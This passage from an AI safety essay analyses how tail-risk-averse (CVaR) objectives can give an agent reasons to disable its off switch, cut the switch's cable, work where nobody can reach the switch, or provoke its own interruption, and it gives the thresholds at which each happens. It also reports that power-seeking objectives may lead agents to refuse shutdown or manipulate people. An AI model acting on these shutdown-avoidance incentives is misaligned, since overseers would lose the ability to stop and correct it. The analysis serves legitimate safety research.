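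The cap also weakens over a sequence of choices, as it does for iterated CVaR. Suppose sabotage takes five steps, and people take each one 10% of the time for innocent reasons. If the steps are independent, people complete all five in one run out of 100,000. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh at every step could complete them every time. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Quantilizing over whole policies would restore the cap, but the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for MDPs that uses a penalty in the reward. It generalises the case of repeated games with independent costs.

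A quantilizer could also rank its actions by CVaR. Disabling the switch would then rank near the top, but with $q = 0.1$ the agent would choose it at most ten times as often as people do. This seems a better use of tail risk than minimising it, as long as the designer has a base distribution they can trust.

### Changing what counts as a loss

A designer could instead try to remove interruptions from the tail by measuring every loss relative to inaction, since the work would also remain unfinished if the agent did nothing. Simply subtracting the loss from inaction, 100, does not change the agent's choices, because CVaR is translation invariant. Accepting interruptions now scores −60 and disabling the switch −90, so the agent still disables it.

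To avoid rewarding control, the safety criterion has to count only losses beyond those from inaction. Accepting interruptions then scores 0 and disabling the switch scores 10, where lower is better, so the agent leaves the switch alone. The criterion also gives the agent no reason to work, since finishing the task scores the same as doing nothing. The task therefore needs a separate objective, such as the expected number of finished deliveries.

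This remedy fails if half-finished work is worse than none. Suppose an interrupted robot leaves a pallet in an aisle, and the resulting loss is $L$ more than the loss from inaction. The CVaR of interruptions is $0.4L$, so the agent disables the switch when $L$ exceeds 25.

The designer also has to decide when the hypothetical inaction begins. If it begins at the start of the run, an agent that prevents an accident with a loss of 100 can later cause a loss of 100 itself without exceeding the baseline. If it begins at the present moment, a robot driving towards someone at full speed can treat a collision as the baseline, because doing nothing would lead to one.

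A simpler option is to score every interrupted run as 0. Accepting interruptions again beats disabling the switch, because its CVaR is 0 rather than 10. But the agent no longer has any reason to keep the switch working, so it will take a shortcut that cuts the switch's cable if this avoids a loss of 1. It may even have an incentive to get itself stopped. If its work has a 4% chance of an accident with a loss of 100, carrying on has a CVaR of 80, so the agent will provoke an interruption before starting if it can do so at a loss of 5.

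### Fewer means, or a penalty for using them

The designer could instead forbid the agent to accept a loss of more than 5 for anything besides its task, which would prevent it from disabling the switch. But avoiding interruptions is still worth up to 40 to the agent, so it will use any permitted method with a smaller loss, such as working where nobody can reach the switch. The same limit might also rule out useful precautions, such as an expensive gate at a loading dock.

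A penalty on impact or power has to outweigh the incentive for control. For one run, the penalty for disabling the switch must exceed 30, which is the CVaR of interruptions minus the certain loss of 10. For ten runs, it must exceed 124. If all the losses double, the penalty must double too. A penalty large enough for long, important tasks could stop the agent from doing anything useful on short ones. The measure of impact also matters. For example, penalizing the distance between the world's initial and final states would also penalize a successful delivery.

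*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes making human power the objective, where power means people's ability to attain a wide variety of goals. Even an agent with this objective might sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed, and might manipulate what people believe. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives the same warning. The likely reason is that stopping an agent whose help increases people's power would reduce that power.

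The 2025 paper also suggests making the system assume that it has a small chance of turning into an agent that acts at random or minimises human power. The purpose there is to keep people from depending on the system, but under CVaR this assumption could protect the off switch. Suppose the agent expects to malfunction on 1% of runs, people can stop a malfunction in time, and those stops make up half of the interruptions. With the switch working, the CVaR is still 40. With the switch disabled, a malfunction adds a loss of 500, so the CVaR is

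$$10 + \frac{0.01 \times 500}{0.05} = 110.$$

The tail-averse agent now has a strong reason to keep the switch working. Of the remedies here, only this one makes tail aversion a reason to preserve oversight. But the effect disappears if the agent comes to believe that malfunctions happen on fewer than 0.3% of runs, which it might after a long record of good behaviour. The loss function also has to include the harm a malfunction would do.

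### Tail risk in training from human feedback

Developers already train language models with CVaR, though for a narrower purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. The usual objective is the average reward over all responses, but the risk-averse version described in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* averages over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses.

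*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) used this objective to reduce rare toxic or negative outputs. It tested the method on three text-generation tasks with GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, both small and old by current standards. The resulting models were more careful with toxic prompts and did better than ordinary RLHF models over all prompts.

In these tasks a bad outcome is a bad piece of text, so the model can avoid it only by writing something else. An incentive to control other things could appear if developers applied the same objective to long tasks in which the model uses tools and people can interrupt it.

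RLHF also keeps the model close to a base model, much as a quantilizer stays close to its base distribution. It usually does this with a penalty on KL divergence, which limits how much more likely responses become on average but sets no cap for any single response. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the reward model wrongly gives a rare response an enormous reward, the trained model may produce it often. Carey similarly warns that methods that add a reward to an imitation term can suffer arbitrarily severe losses if the reward is wrong.

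Errors in the reward can do more damage under CVaR than under the mean, because an error confined to the worst outcomes can count up to $1/\alpha$ times as much. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study an agent that learns after each run only whether a person prefers that run to a fixed reference run, while an adversary can reverse up to $C$ of these answers over $K$ runs.

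Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about features of the reward that it still knows little about, since a false answer there would mislead it most. It then plans by tracking the running reward. They measure regret, the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the best CVaR. When the transition probabilities are known, the main terms in their upper bound grow like

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

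where $d$ is the number of reward features and $\kappa$ measures how informative the comparisons are. Going from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 0.05$ multiplies the ordinary learning term by about 4.5, but the term for flipped answers by 20.

The experiments tested the method on a two-step problem with nine possible first choices and four outcomes. They used $\alpha = 0.2$, 6,000 runs and 20 flipped answers, with each test repeated ten times.

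| Transition probabilities | Regret with weighting | Regret without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 2,603 to 2,700 | 5,367 to 5,505 |
| Learned | 3,559 to 3,630 | 5,943 to 6,026 |

The ranges cover average results under four kinds of attack. A third method, which ignored the possibility of flipped answers, sometimes had even lower regret. But its uncertainty estimates became unreliable, and with 80 flips they failed in every trial. None of the tests used a language model, so they don't show how much a few false ratings would affect one trained with CVaR.

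### From small gambles to large ones

Forethought's proposal to train AIs to be risk-averse has a practical difficulty. Developers can afford to reward a model for choices about small sums, but its caution has to hold when the prize is a successful rebellion. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on gambles with prizes up to $100, then tested whether its caution held for far larger prizes. At astronomical stakes, the model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2% of the time before training and 70% after training on worked examples.

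That is a large change across an enormous gap in scale, but a 70% cooperation rate is too low for a model that faces this choice many times. If it faced five independent choices, it would cooperate in all five only 17% of the time.

Dhoot and colleagues tried to make the caution more general by writing a description of a risk-averse character and training each model to behave as it would with that description always in its context. When they changed the format of the test, the two Qwen models trained this way chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the gambles themselves. On two Gemma models, training on the gambles did at least as well. When the models had to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, those trained on gambles often put everything into the risky option. The larger Gemma model trained on the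 character was too cautious on every question designed to test its exact degree of risk aversion.

All this training targeted CARA, so the results are only weak evidence about CVaR. In one test question, the model has $70,000 and chooses between two gambles. The first gains $28,000 with probability 86%, and the second gains $890,000 with probability 78%. If either gamble fails, the model loses everything. The correct answer for CARA with $a = 0.01$ is the first gamble. A CVaR agent would choose it only if its $\alpha$ were between 0.14 and about 0.23. With a smaller $\alpha$ it would be indifferent, because both gambles have the same worst outcome, and with a larger one it would choose the second.

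Thornley told a reader of Forethought's proposal that it is hard to be confident that risk aversion, or any other safety property, would generalise far in a badly misaligned model. The proposal claims only that risk aversion is likely enough to generalise to be worth trying as one line of defence.

### Whose attitude to risk?

Even if training can give an agent a particular $\alpha$, someone has to choose it. A chatbot can describe a gamble and let the user decide, but an agent that trades or drives on the user's behalf makes the decision itself. Suppose an investment has an equal chance of gaining $8,000 and losing $5,000. A user with large savings might want the agent to accept, while one who needs the money for rent might not, so no single $\alpha$ would suit both.

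Forethought wants an AI to be cautious with its own resources but not necessarily with other people's, and Dhoot and colleagues' results partly fit this plan. In the Gemma models, risk aversion about money carried over strongly to computing time but less to a user's money. But it also carried over less to choices about lives, where a developer might want more caution.

A user's preference is also a poor guide when other people bear the losses. Someone who hires a delivery robot may ignore an accident that happens once in 100,000 trips. A company that runs a million such trips should expect about ten, and the people hurt may not have agreed to the risk. This suggests letting users choose $\alpha$ for their own losses and having the developer or the law set limits on harm to others.

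A user who asks for more caution may also make the agent harder to stop. In the off-switch example, the CVaR of accepting interruptions is $2/\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is at least 0.02, so an agent that can reliably disable the switch at a loss of 10 will do so at any $\alpha$ from 0.02 up to 0.2. If a user lowers $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 to protect their deliveries, the agent goes from leaving the switch alone to disabling it. Developers who let users set $\alpha$ would need to exclude interruptions from the losses that $\alpha$ applies to, and ensure by some other means that the agent keeps its switch working.
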